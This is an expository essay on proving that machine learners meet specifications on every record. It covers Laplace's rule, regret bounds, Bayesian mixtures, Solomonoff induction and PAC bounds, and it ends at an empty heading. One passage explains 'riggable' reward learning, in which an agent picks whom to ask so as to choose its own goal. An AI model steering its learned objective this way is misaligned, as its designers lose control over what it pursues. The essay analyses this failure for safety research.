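# Proving That a Machine Learner Meets Its Specification on Every Possible Observation Record

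## What does it mean to prove something about a learner?

In machine learning, a computer builds a program from data instead of a person writing it by hand. For example, a learning procedure can turn a set of labelled emails into a rule that filters spam from new emails. People usually judge both the procedure and the rule by trying them on examples and counting the mistakes. Formal verification instead uses a mathematical proof, usually checked by a machine, that a system satisfies a precise statement in every case the statement covers. Computer scientists have worked on such proofs for more than half a century, according to the NASA report *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (van Wesel and Goodloe, 2017). Nearly all of that work concerned programs written by hand. A learning procedure is harder to verify because its results depend on data that may not exist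 yet.

### Records, learners and specifications

An observation record is the finite sequence or set of data that a learner has received, such as a training set, a list of coin tosses, or a log of everything a robot did and saw. A learner is a function from observation records to outputs, and an output may be a model, a prediction or an estimate. Philosophers of science use the same definition. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Basic Formal Definitions*, an inductive method is a function that assigns a hypothesis to each finite sequence of evidence, and "learner" and "scientist" are other names for the same function. In the running example there, after one green emerald, or two, or fifty, the "natural projection rule" returns the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. The learner is the rule, not the hypothesis, and it returns a different hypothesis for a record that includes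 a blue emerald.

Van Wesel and Goodloe put the same thing in a programmer's terms: a learner is a higher-order function, which takes in data and returns a new program. That new program, fixed for one particular record, is the trained model. (Many training procedures also use random numbers. To keep the definition, one can count the random numbers as part of the record, or let the output be a probability distribution.)

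A specification, S, states precisely what output somebody wants for each record D. It may give one ideal output or a set of acceptable ones. Van Wesel and Goodloe consider this the main difficulty, and say it is almost impossible to construct a formal specification of a machine learning program. They cite Liang's informal attempt, in which the input is training data and the output is a weight vector with an estimated accuracy, but they see no clear way to make it formal. Their view seems right for an image classifier, since nobody can write down what makes a picture a picture of a cat, but it is too pessimistic for simple estimators, as the example below shows.

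S must also depend on the record alone, which rules out some specifications we might want. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from the aviation, rail and car industries, describes supervised learning as a search for a function close to some target function. It attributes the remaining gap to several sources. The best function in the hypothesis class (the set of candidates from which the learner chooses) may still differ from the target, the training set is only a sample, and the search may stop before it finds the best candidate for that sample. The gap is measured from an unknown target, which the record does not determine. For example, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time gives two heads in a row with probability 0.49, and a fair coin does so with probability 0.25. No function of the record "two heads" can return the right bias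 for both coins. Approximation within ε therefore means only that the learner's output differs by at most ε, in a stated measure of distance, from the output that S assigns to the same record.

With L for the learner, the central claim is:

for every record D, distance(L(D), S(D)) ≤ ε

L and S are both fixed before any data arrives, so this is a claim about two functions. It is the same sort of claim as "for every whole number n, n² + n is even", which one can prove without knowing which n will come up. Van Wesel and Goodloe make the same point about proofs that a learning algorithm converges, which need no concrete data because they consider arbitrary data. In the same report, they also warn that machine learning algorithms derive some of their properties from their training data, which makes guarantees difficult. The two remarks are compatible because the function that maps records to models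 stays the same even though the trained model's properties change with each record.

The claim above applies to each output separately and to every record, including highly improbable records and those composed by an adversary. PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantees, by contrast, allow a small chance of an unlucky draw of data, and regret bounds compare a learner's total loss with that of the best fixed candidate in hindsight. The claim's coverage still depends on what counts as a record. If D ranges over lists of zeros and ones, the theorem doesn't cover a list with a missing entry.

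### Why not run it on everything?

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered testing every input to something much simpler than a learner, a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. He counted 2^54 possible multiplications (the passage is reprinted in Scenario Plus' *Classic Book Review*). At some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. His much-repeated conclusion was that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none remain.

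Taken literally, Dijkstra's remark about testing is a bit too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a newsletter essay on the remark, lists exceptions that Dijkstra himself discussed. If a function has few possible inputs, a tester can check them all. A tester can also sort the inputs into classes, prove that a correct result on one member of a class implies correct results on the rest, and then test one member of each class.

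The essay also defends testing on grounds of cost, and I think fairly few people who have used a prover would disagree.

A few tests may catch a real bug, but a partial proof is worth little, and provers raise false alarms. In the essay's example, Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, finds an out-of-range error in a short list-searching function. After the programmer fixes it, Dafny flags a problem with an empty list that can never occur. The example's specification was also wrong. It rejected a correct answer on the list [a, r, x, r], and the writer noticed only while checking the essay for errors. A proof shows that a program conforms to its specification, but a person has to get the specification right.

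### One proof in full

Take a record D of n zeros and ones, of which k are ones. It might log whether a pump failed on each of n days. Let the specification be the observed frequency, S(D) = k/n. Let the learner be Laplace's rule, after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace:

L(D) = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

The rule amounts to pretending that the record held one extra one and one extra zero, so it never returns exactly 0 or exactly 1. Distance is the ordinary absolute difference between two numbers. Over a common denominator,

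L(D) − S(D) = [n(k + 1) − k(n + 2)] / [n(n + 2)] = (n − 2k) / [n(n + 2)]

because the two nk terms cancel. Since k counts ones among n entries, it lies between 0 and n, so n − 2k lies between −n and n. Therefore

|L(D) − S(D)| ≤ n / [n(n + 2)] = 1/(n + 2)

and that is the whole proof. For n = 98 the bound is 1/100. If 30 of the 98 entries are ones, the learner returns 0.31, the observed frequency is about 0.306, and the gap is about 0.004. The gap vanishes when exactly half the entries are ones. It reaches the full 0.01 on two records, the one with no ones (0.01 against 0) and the one with nothing else (0.99 against 1), so no smaller bound would be true.

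There are 2^98 records of length 98, about 3 × 10^29, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years. Sorting the records into classes reduces the work, because L and S depend only on k when n is fixed. For n = 98, it would be enough to test 99 cases, one for each value of k, but those tests would not establish the result for n = 99. The algebra covers every length from 1 up. It also shows that a record needs at least 1/ε − 2 observations to guarantee a tolerance of ε, which means 98 observations for 0.01 and 998 for 0.001. With a single observation the gap is 1/3. The theorem does not apply to the empty record, because k/n has no value there, although Laplace's rule still returns 1/2.

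The proof uses only one fact about the data, that k lies between 0 and n. It does not assume that the samples are independent and identically distributed. Van Wesel and Goodloe describe this as the most common assumption about training data, and say that it always fails to some degree once a system is in use. The inequality would hold even if the pump were wearing out or somebody had invented the log. One fact is enough because S(D) refers only to the 98 days in the record, so the proof does not show whether 0.31 is a sensible forecast for day 99.

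### Four things a proof can be about

The inequality above is a mathematical fact about the learning algorithm. It assumes exact arithmetic and doesn't cover mistakes made in writing the code. For example, in C and several other languages, dividing one integer by another throws away the remainder. A programmer who implements Laplace's rule by typing (k+1)/(n+2) with integer variables gets 0 on every record, because k + 1 is always smaller than n + 2. On a record of all ones, the program is then off by 1, the largest error possible, even though the theorem is still true. Dijkstra discussed this gap between proof and program in a 1970 section titled "On the validity of proofs versus the validity of implementations". *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) suggests proving a property once for the algorithm, then transferring it to each program through a formal definition of what it means to implement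 that algorithm. So far, this is a hope for what such definitions could allow.

A proof about the program itself would catch the division bug. But it rests on a mathematical description of how the program behaves, which may be idealized. In *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, Urban and Miné (2021) note that some tools reason about real numbers, although the machine uses floating-point numbers and rounds at each step. They also describe how aircraft software makers address such gaps by combining tools. Frama-C proves properties of individual C functions, assuming that arithmetic never overflows and pointers are valid. Astrée checks that assumption across the whole program. CompCert, a compiler whose developers verified it in a proof assistant (a program that checks each step of a formal proof), then ensures that the compiled binary matches the source. If any one of the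 three is missing, the other two guarantee less than they appear to. Even all three together don't protect against faulty hardware or bad records. If a broken sensor logs every failure as a zero, the verified program still computes the specified answer, but from false data.

Most of the existing work concerns neither of these. Urban and Miné found that the large majority of methods verify trained neural networks, and that training and data preparation get much less attention. This is understandable because once training stops, the model no longer changes, and conventional verification applies to it. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026), for example, checks trained models of lateral spreading, the sideways movement of ground in an earthquake, against physical rules. The solver returns either a proof or a concrete input on which the model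 breaks the rule. Forcing the models to be monotone, so that a prediction can only move one way as a given feature grows, fixed the violation of one of four specifications but left the other three unsatisfied.

That study includes two kinds of guarantee. It enforces monotonicity by restricting the hypothesis class, so that property should hold for any training data. The solver's result applies only to the model it checked, and no longer holds once someone retrains on new measurements. *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) treats a system retrained on a different data set as a copy of the original, and examines how much of the original's trustworthiness the copy keeps.

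A proof about a trained model can also concern the wrong computation. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pipeline, in which engineers train a network in one framework, export it to another format and verify the exported version. The export can lose control flow, and the two versions can differ over padding or masks. The paper points out that a robustness certificate for the wrong padding convention does not cover the intended computation. Rounding matters too, and the paper cites work by Jia and Rinard, who exploited numerical error to refute robustness claims. TorchLean defines the network once, inside the proof assistant Lean, and uses that definition for both execution and verification. The paper marks the fast code that runs on graphics processors as outside the verified part.

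A proof about a learner can concern the learning algorithm, the trained model, or a single output, which is the narrowest case. Van Wesel and Goodloe use the toy example of an automatic gearbox whose controller learns when to shift by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm. The theorem that Q-learning converges is about the algorithm. If engineers freeze the controller, they can check that it never chooses "shift down" in first gear, which is a fact about the trained model. Or they can add a monitor that intercepts each action and makes the controller choose another if the action is illegal. The monitor works even while the controller keeps learning, when a proof about an earlier version of the model would no longer apply. But each check covers only one action, and the monitor needs a rule it can evaluate while the system runs, such as "no downshift in first gear". An image classifier's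 answers usually can't be checked this way, because the right answer isn't available while the classifier is in use.

### Learners of goals

The outputs so far have been numbers, hypotheses and models. They could just as well be goals. In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions to collect as much reward as it can, and a reward function sets how much each outcome earns. Reward functions are hard to write by hand, so researchers often have the agent learn one from people. Stuart_Armstrong (2017), in *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning*, gives a definition meant to cover every process of this kind:

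P: H_m → Δℛ

A history is a sequence of actions and observations. H_m is the set of all histories of m steps, ℛ is a finite set of candidate reward functions, and Δℛ is the set of probability distributions over ℛ. Whether the agent watches human behaviour or asks questions, after m steps it has a probability for each candidate. Armstrong treats the map from histories to these probabilities as equivalent to the learning algorithm.

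This is a learner in the sense above, with a history as its observation record. Given a specification S(h) that says which distribution each history h ought to produce, and a distance between distributions (say, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of candidates), the central claim carries over unchanged:

for every history h, distance(P(h), S(h)) ≤ ε

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. A child deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor asks one parent and adopts the answer. With two parents and two possible answers, there are four possible histories. The learning process puts probability 1 on the banker's reward function if the parent says "banker", and on the doctor's if the parent says "doctor". If the specification is "adopt the career that the parent you asked names", checking the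 four histories proves that the process meets it with ε = 0.

Unlike the pump log, a history contains the learner's own actions, so the learner can influence which record turns up. Suppose the mother would say banker, the father would say doctor, and the child knows this. The example gives the banker's career a reward of 10 and the doctor's a reward of 1, so a child seeking reward asks the mother. The process matches its specification on all four histories, yet the child has chosen its own goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable, meaning that the reward function the agent can expect to learn depends on how it acts. If instead the parents always agree, but the child does not know on which career, asking either one reveals a fact about the world, and they call the process uninfluenceable. The map P is identical in both cases, so no statement about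 P alone can distinguish them without a description of the environment.

A proof that L(D) stays within ε of S(D) on every record does not show whether S(D) is a good target for the learner.

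## Which guarantees hold for every record, and which only for most?

Laplace's rule stays close to its specification on every pump log because the observed frequency depends only on days already in the log. People usually want more from a learner, such as a true hypothesis or a good forecast for tomorrow. No learner can forecast well on every record, since two records can agree up to today and differ tomorrow. Some weaker guarantees hold on every record, without any assumption about where the data come from. They either do not specify when the learner will be right, or compare it with other predictors instead of with the truth.

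### Right in the end, but nobody knows when

Formal learning theory studies which methods of inquiry reach the truth, and on which sequences of observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* begins with an ornithologist who examines ravens one at a time and wants to know whether all ravens are black. A "bold" method answers yes once the first raven is found to be black. It keeps that answer until a raven of another colour appears, and answers no from then on.

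If only black ravens ever appear, the bold method is right from the first bird. If the first white raven is bird number k, the method is right from bird k onwards. So it settles on the right answer on every infinite sequence, however rare white ravens are and whoever chooses the birds. ("Right" here means right about the ravens that appear in the sequence.) A sceptical method that answers only when the evidence is conclusive never gives a false answer, but if all the ravens are black it never answers.

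A record of a million black ravens could be the start of an all-black sequence or of one in which the next bird is white. Any learner, however clever, gives the same answer in both cases, and in one of them that answer is wrong. The encyclopedia entry quotes William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer. The bold method is, however, guaranteed to change its mind at most once.

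Other questions need an assumption even for eventual success. Suppose the rival hypotheses are that all but finitely many swans are white, and that all but finitely many are black. After 100 white swans and 50 black ones, either group could be the exceptions, and no finite record refutes either hypothesis. A method that waits for a refutation can therefore stay wrong forever. The entry gives a rule that works, which is to switch to the rival hypothesis whenever more than 70% of the swans so far have the colour it favours. After the last exception, the majority colour's share climbs towards 100% and the rule settles on the true hypothesis. This guarantee covers only records that fit one of the two hypotheses, which excludes a record where black and white swans alternate forever.

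### Nearly as good as the best candidate

Somebody who has to decide each morning whether to service a pump can't wait for a learner that is only guaranteed to be right eventually. A more useful guarantee limits how much the learner's total loss can exceed that of the best candidate on a fixed list. The exponential weights algorithm provides this guarantee on every record.

Suppose there are N forecasting rules. On day t, rule i has a loss ℓ_t(i) between 0 and 1, which the learner sees only after choosing. The algorithm works as follows:

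1. Give every rule a weight of 1.
2. Each day, choose a rule at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follow it.
3. When the losses come in, multiply the weight of each rule i by e^(−ηℓ_t(i)), where η is a positive number fixed in advance.

Rules with large past losses therefore fade, but none disappears. Write p_t(i) for the probability of choosing rule i on day t, and a_t for the learner's expected loss that day, which is the sum of p_t(i)ℓ_t(i) over all the rules. The proof tracks the total weight W_t, which starts at N. One day's update gives

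W_t / W_(t−1) = Σ p_t(i) e^(−ηℓ_t(i)) ≤ e^(−ηa_t + η²/8)

The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma, a standard fact about random quantities that lie between 0 and 1. Let A be the learner's total expected loss over T days. Multiplying the daily inequalities together gives

W_T ≤ N e^(−ηA + η²T/8)

The total weight is also at least the weight of the best rule alone, which is e^(−ηB) if B is that rule's total loss. Putting the two facts together, taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

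A − B ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The left side is the regret. A small η makes the first term large and a large η makes the second one large. They balance at η = √(8 ln N / T), where the bound becomes

regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2)

With N = 16 rules and T = 1,000 days, η is about 0.15 and the regret is at most about 37, or 0.037 a day. Over 100,000 days the bound is 372, or 0.0037 a day. Doubling the number of rules to 32 would raise the 1,000-day bound only from 37 to about 42. If nobody knows T in advance, the learner can restart with a new η for stretches of 1, 2, 4, 8 days and so on, which multiplies the bound by at most about 3.4.

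Every step in the proof holds for any table of losses between 0 and 1. The only probability comes from the learner's own random choices. An adversary may know the algorithm and pick each day's losses to hurt it, as long as the adversary cannot foresee the next random choice. If the learner instead picked between the rules "the pump will fail" and "the pump will not fail" by a fixed formula, an adversary who knew the formula could make it wrong on all 1,000 days, even though one of the two rules would be wrong on at most 500.

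In the central claim's terms, S(D) is the best rule in hindsight and the "distance" is a difference in total loss. This is a weaker sense of approximation than the one for Laplace's rule, because the learner's daily choices may be completely different from the best rule's. The best rule may also perform poorly. If the best of the 16 rules is wrong on 500 days, the learner can be wrong on 537 and still satisfy the theorem. The comparison also uses the losses that actually occurred. When a learner's actions affect what happens next, as with the child who chose which parent to ask, a rule's recorded losses may differ from those it would have had if the learner had followed it from the start.

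### Bayesian mixtures

Forecasts are often probabilities, and log loss is the usual way to score them. If a forecaster gave probability q to the outcome that occurred, the loss is −ln q, in units called nats. The loss is 0.01 nats if q was 0.99, and 4.6 nats if q was 0.01. The loss has no upper limit, so the previous proof doesn't apply, but a stronger result has a shorter proof.

Each candidate i gives a probability ν_i(x) to any finite sequence x. A Bayesian mixture gives the candidates positive prior weights w_i that add up to 1, and predicts with the weighted average

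ξ(x) = Σ w_i ν_i(x)

Its forecast for the next observation is the ratio of ξ for the longer sequence to ξ for the shorter one. This is the same as averaging the candidates' forecasts after Bayes' rule has updated their weights. When one multiplies these ratios together, everything cancels except ξ of the whole sequence, so the mixture's total log loss is −ln ξ(x). A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so ξ(x) ≥ w_i ν_i(x). Taking logarithms,

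−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln ν_i(x) + ln(1/w_i)

The mixture's total loss exceeds that of candidate i by at most ln(1/w_i) on every sequence. With 1,024 equally weighted candidates, this bound is 6.9 nats, however long the sequence is. The proof does not require any candidate to be true.

Laplace's rule is a mixture of this kind. Its candidates are all the coins with a fixed bias between 0 and 1, equally weighted. No single bias has positive weight on a continuous list, so ln(1/w) is infinite and the bound above is useless, but we can calculate another bound directly. Laplace's rule assigns a sequence of T entries with k ones the probability 1/[(T + 1) × C(T, k)], where C(T, k) is the number of such sequences. A fixed bias gives all C(T, k) sequences the same probability, and these probabilities add up to at most 1, so it can't assign any of them more than 1/C(T, k). Laplace's rule therefore loses at most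 ln(T + 1) nats more than the best bias in hindsight, a bound that grows slowly with the length of the record. For the 98-day log the bound is 4.6 nats, and a log with no failures reaches it exactly.

### The price of approximating a mixture

A learner can rarely compute a mixture over a large class exactly. Suppose it approximates the mixture, and every probability it predicts is at least e^(−ε) times the mixture's. For ε = 0.01, no prediction is more than about 1% below the mixture's. The approximation then adds at most ε to the log loss each day, and at most εT over T days.

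The extra loss can reach that limit. Suppose the approximation lowers the probability of one of the two outcomes by 1% each day. On a record where that outcome happens every day, the extra loss over 10,000 days is 100 nats, about fourteen times the 6.9 nats lost by not knowing which of 1,024 equally weighted candidates is best. To keep the extra loss to one nat, ε would have to be 0.0001. A proof of approximation at each step therefore preserves a guarantee about total loss only if the tolerance shrinks as the record grows.

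Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, instead measure the approximation over whole sequences, using its average extra log loss η, in bits, on sequences drawn from the mixture itself. (This η is unrelated to the one in exponential weights.) If the data come from one particular candidate with prior weight w, the exact mixture's expected squared errors in the predicted probabilities have a total of order log(1/w). The approximation can add a further term of order η/w. With w = 1/1,024 and η = 0.1, log₂(1/w) is 10 and η/w is about 102. Averaged over the candidates according to their weights, however, the approximation adds at most 0.69η, or 0.07, where the factor 0.69 converts bits to nats.

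The proof that the η/w term is unavoidable starts with an opening stretch of data to which the mixture gives a tiny probability q, and a candidate that always produces that opening. The approximation is correct everywhere except after this opening, where its next n predictions are coin flips. The mixture rarely produces the opening, so the coin flips add at most qn bits of error on average. But if the data come from the chosen candidate, all n predictions are bad. With q = 1/1,000 and an average error limit of η = 0.1 bits, 100 predictions in a row can be bad.

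Li and Teng give this as one reason a system can have excellent average benchmark scores and still do badly on rare tasks. In their model, the remedy is to raise the rare family's share of the training data to some larger value λ. The penalty then depends on λ rather than on how rare the family was originally. Their paper is a recent preprint, and they report that they used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs, then checked and revised them. The central construction, at least, is easy to verify by hand.

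### Solomonoff induction as an ideal specification

The mixture bound raises an obvious question, which is what happens if the list contains every predictor a computer could run. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a mixture in the 1960s. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the standard definition:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x, on a fixed universal Turing machine (an idealized computer that can run any program), and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a 100-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 110-bit one. The forecast for the next bit is again a ratio, M of x with that bit appended, divided by M of x.

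Solomonoff induction gives each predictor a weight of about 2^(−K), where K is the predictor's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest program. By the mixture argument, Solomonoff induction's total log loss on any sequence exceeds that predictor's by at most about K bits. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives this bound and adds that individual machines can still beat Solomonoff induction on particular sequences. For example, a machine that prints only zeros has no loss on the all-zeros sequence, while Solomonoff induction has a little.

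M is an attractive specification because it assigns a prediction to every record, can be defined without seeing the data, and is competitive with any program one might have preferred. It depends on the choice of machine, but switching machines changes program lengths by at most the length of a translator between the two. That length is a constant, though it may be large.

The worse difficulty is that no program can compute M. Running more programs for longer gives better approximations, but there is no general way to tell how close they are, because a program that has printed nothing so far may still print something. Every computable learner also fails on some sequences for which Solomonoff induction's total loss stays finite. So M can only be an ideal, and any proof about a real learner has to establish something more limited.

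Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, prove that on every string M's log loss is at most a constant more than that of an ordinary Bayesian model with continuous parameters, such as a network's weights. The model must be computable, and its probabilities must vary smoothly with the parameters and stay above some positive minimum.

The proof builds a program that samples from a discretized version of the model. At step t the program uses a grid fine enough to keep the error in log probability below 1/t². The errors then add up to at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, or about 1.64 nats, however long the string is, whereas a fixed error of ε per step would add up to εT over T steps. The theorem shows that the ideal does about as well as the Bayesian model or better, but it doesn't show that the Bayesian model approximates the ideal.

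### Do neural networks approximate it?

Sterkenburg (2026) remarks that researchers now regularly bring in Solomonoff induction as a possible part of the explanation for why deep learning works. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, Lucius Bushnaq describes a talk in which he sketched such an account "with a lot of hand waving". In this account, Bayesian learning over a network's parameters would resemble Solomonoff induction with limits on memory and running time. Gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, would approximate that Bayesian learning with less computation.

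Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, works on the first step. (SLT is singular learning theory, which describes Bayesian learning on networks, and AIT is algorithmic information theory, which includes Solomonoff induction.) The learner sees a series of inputs and predicts a yes-or-no label for each, and some probabilistic program generates the labels. The inputs can come from anywhere, so the theorem still applies if a learner trains on photographs of animals outdoors and then has to classify animals indoors.

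Bushnaq first considers a mixture over all programs of one fixed length, with fixed limits on running time and memory. All the programs have the same weight, but behavior that a short program can produce gets more total weight, because a short program can be padded in many ways. If 30 bits are enough to produce some behavior, the remaining 70 bits of a 100-bit program can be anything, so 2^70 of the 2^100 programs behave the same way and together have a weight of 2^(−30). By the mixture argument, the total loss in bits is then at most that of any program in the mixture plus the length of that program's shortest version.

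For networks, parameter settings take the place of programs. The prior is uniform over a box of possible settings. Pick any setting w*, and find the fraction of the box whose predicted log probabilities match those of w* to within ε bits on every possible input. Let C be the number of halvings that takes one from the whole box to that fraction, so that a fraction of 2^(−500) means C = 500. After N labels,

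total loss ≤ total loss of w* + C + Nε

With C = 500, ε = 0.01 and N = 10,000, the Bayesian learner loses at most 600 bits more than w*. We can choose ε afterwards to minimize the bound. Lowering the tolerance ε reduces Nε but increases C, because fewer settings match that closely. Bushnaq states the result as an expectation over the random labels, but the proof applies to each sequence individually, so the inequality holds for every record of inputs and labels.

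This is one of the few guarantees that Bayesian learning on networks has under distribution shift. It is useful only if some setting w* predicts well and C is not enormous. Bushnaq leaves open how to estimate C for an actual network, which is hard because the definition of C refers to every possible input. The theorem also compares the learner with the best setting of the same network, not with the best short program.

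To connect the two, Bushnaq states a pair of conjectures. The first is that program-based induction does nearly as well as any network it has the resources to simulate, and he guesses that something like this is true. The argument needs the second, that a Bayesian network does nearly as well as any short program. He thinks this is probably false for arbitrary architectures, because a family of polynomials also fits his definition of a network but can't simulate a general computer. Transformers that write out intermediate steps can simulate one, but proving the conjecture for them was harder than he expected. Parameters that the simulated program doesn't use must not disturb the computation, whatever their values, and his constructions kept making the program-length term too large.

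In an earlier exchange under *Proof idea SLT to AIT*, a commenter points out that any countable list with any positive weights gives the ln(1/w) bound, so program length appears only if somebody builds it into the prior. For a continuous family, the main term in the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of observations, as it did for Laplace's rule, and the prior affects only a constant. Bushnaq replies that if a recurrent network can simulate a universal computer, a uniform prior over parameters automatically favours short programs, because a shorter program leaves more parameters free. At that point his bound multiplied program length by a factor that grew with the network's width. He thought he could bring the factor down to 1 but said he had no proof. The padding argument makes his reply plausible, but the theorem is still missing.

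Even a proof of both conjectures would not cover gradient descent. A commenter on *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* says Bayesian conditioning is typically "a completely different learning algorithm", because gradient descent searches locally. The two can differ greatly on parity problems, where the label depends on whether some unknown subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. A Bayesian learner that considers every subset can identify the right one from roughly as many random examples as there are input bits. But any two different subsets give different labels on exactly half of all inputs, so a guess that is wrong by a single bit scores no better than any other wrong guess, and a local search gets almost no information about which way to move. Nobody in these discussions offers a theorem that covers the step from Bayesian conditioning to gradient descent, and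 for networks as people actually train them, the link to Solomonoff induction is still a conjecture.

### Probably approximately correct

The guarantees so far need no assumption about the source of the data, but they only compare a learner with its candidates. Bounding the actual rate of mistakes on new cases requires assuming that the new cases resemble the old ones. In PAC learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, this assumption is that both come from the same probability distribution P. The learner receives m training examples drawn independently from P and returns a model. Under a PAC guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training examples, the model errs on at most a fraction ε of new examples from P.

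The simplest case has a finite hypothesis class H and assumes that some candidate in H makes no mistakes at all. The learner returns any candidate that fits all the training examples. Consider one bad candidate, whose true error rate is above ε. It fits a single random example with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all m with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad candidates, so the chance that any of them fits everything is at most |H|e^(−εm). This is no more than δ as long as

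m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

A spam filter with 20 on-off settings has 2^20 candidates, or about a million. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the formula gives (13.86 + 6.91)/0.01, so 2,078 examples are enough. The number is this small because the formula assumes that a perfect candidate exists. Without that assumption, the usual argument requires about 104,000 examples to ensure, with the same confidence, that no candidate's true error rate exceeds its training error rate by more than 0.01.

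The theorem holds for every distribution P, but not for every record. Suppose 2% of the mail is in Welsh, and one candidate gets exactly those emails wrong. If the training set contains no Welsh, that candidate fits it perfectly, and the learner may return it even though its 2% error rate is twice the permitted one. The probability of drawing no Welsh emails is 13% with 100 training examples. With 2,078 examples it is below one in 10^18, though still not zero. The theorem's δ bounds the total probability of all such misleading training sets, across all million candidates. A team that has drawn one can't tell from the record, because every example is correct and the model fits them all. If the mail changes after training, the theorem no longer applies.

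Even when δ is small, the loss can be very large in the cases where the guarantee fails. Li and Teng show that when a predictor learns from m training sequences, the probability that its extra log loss far exceeds the unavoidable part falls exponentially in m. Yet the average extra loss can be infinite for every finite m, because the predictor may assign probability zero to an event that never appeared in training, and the log loss is infinite if that event then occurs.

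### "Quite doable"?

In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, published a post called *MIRI's Approach*. It argued that testing a smarter-than-human system is essential, but that people also need to understand why its search process should produce only satisfactory solutions. One commenter replied that form ​ally verifying learning systems up to PAC-style bounds should be "quite doable", since PAC learning was already the foundation of machine learning. The commenter proposed picking ε and δ, then solving for the amount of data.

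Another commenter thought this oversold the model and listed obstacles. PAC learning covers only supervised learning, where every example comes with its right answer, and ignores how learning unfolds over time. Finite automata, very simple machines with a fixed number of states, are not PAC learnable, although people seem to learn them easily. Nobody knew whether a learner could find formulas such as "(short and from a stranger) or (contains a link and no greeting)" in a reasonable time under every distribution. The commenter conceded that modified models help with some of this, for instance by letting the learner ask questions. The discussion left bounds for richer settings as an open research problem, without a theorem showing that they are impossible.

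Each commenter was right about a different part of the problem. The statistical part is easy, as the short proof above shows. The proof also applies to the formulas, since there are only finitely many of a given size. But it assumes a learner that returns a candidate fitting all the data and does not limit how long the search takes, which is the difficulty with automata and formulas. A system that acts in the world poses a further problem, because its actions change which data it sees, and no fixed P describes that data.

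### How tight are the bounds for large networks?

GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters. At 16 bits each, they have 2^(1.98 billion) possible settings. With ε = 0.01, the finite-class formula requires about 138 billion independent examples and a perfect candidate. With much less data, the formula gives an error bound above 100%, which researchers call vacuous because every model satisfies it.

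A neural network's flexibility doesn't guarantee that it will do well on new data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) calls it misleading to credit the success of neural networks, as people often do, to theorems showing that they can approximate any function, since histograms can too. A class of functions that large will fit the training data, but it is too large for uniform convergence, the argument that every candidate's training score is close to its true score, to apply.

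The solution is to give candidates different weights w, chosen before seeing the data. The proof above then works with ln(1/w) in place of ln|H|, the same penalty as in the mixture bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that fits all m examples has an error rate of at most (ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ))/m. A network that can be compressed into b bits can have a weight of about 2^(−b), so more compressible networks get better bounds. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea to learners that return a probability distribution over models.

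The choice of weights can determine whether a bound is informative. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) considers systems that leave a language model unchanged and search only for a good prompt. It notes that there are still so many possible prompts that uninformative weights can make the bound vacuous when data are scarce. For prompts of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, equal weights give ln(1/w) = 216. With 100 examples and δ = 0.001, the bound is then above 200%. If sensible prompts had received more weight in advance and the chosen one had ln(1/w) = 10, the bound would be 17%.

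Progress on bounds for neural networks themselves has been slow. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) traces it from 2017, when Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound for a small network that classified handwritten digits. That bound applied to a network with random parameters, not to a single trained model. Lotfi and colleagues later obtained non-vacuous bounds for language models as large as LLaMA 2, but only after compressing them to 2 bits per parameter. The 2025 paper points out that a bound for the compressed model may not hold for the original.

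*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives a sense of how tight the newer bounds are. With a calibration set of 200,000, its upper bound on GPT-2 Small's loss is 14.84 bits, compared with 15.62 bits for guessing at random from the whole vocabulary. This guarantees that the model does at least as well as guessing at random among about 29,000 of the 50,000 possible tokens, with the correct one included. For the larger Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for random guessing, which is equivalent to guessing among about 12,400 of 256,000 tokens. With a calibration set of 32,000, the bound rises to 15.42 bits for Gemma-2B and to 20.11 for GPT-2 Small, which is worse than random guessing.

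## What have proof assistants checked about learning algorithms and their code?

Anyone can check the proof about Laplace's rule in a minute, but proofs about more useful learners run to many pages, and experts miss mistakes in them. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) describes a peer-reviewed reinforcement learning paper that needed an erratum because a major result was entirely wrong, and a well-established textbook in the field whose second edition repaired a major gap in the first. A proof assistant reduces this risk because a computer checks every step.

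### What users still have to trust

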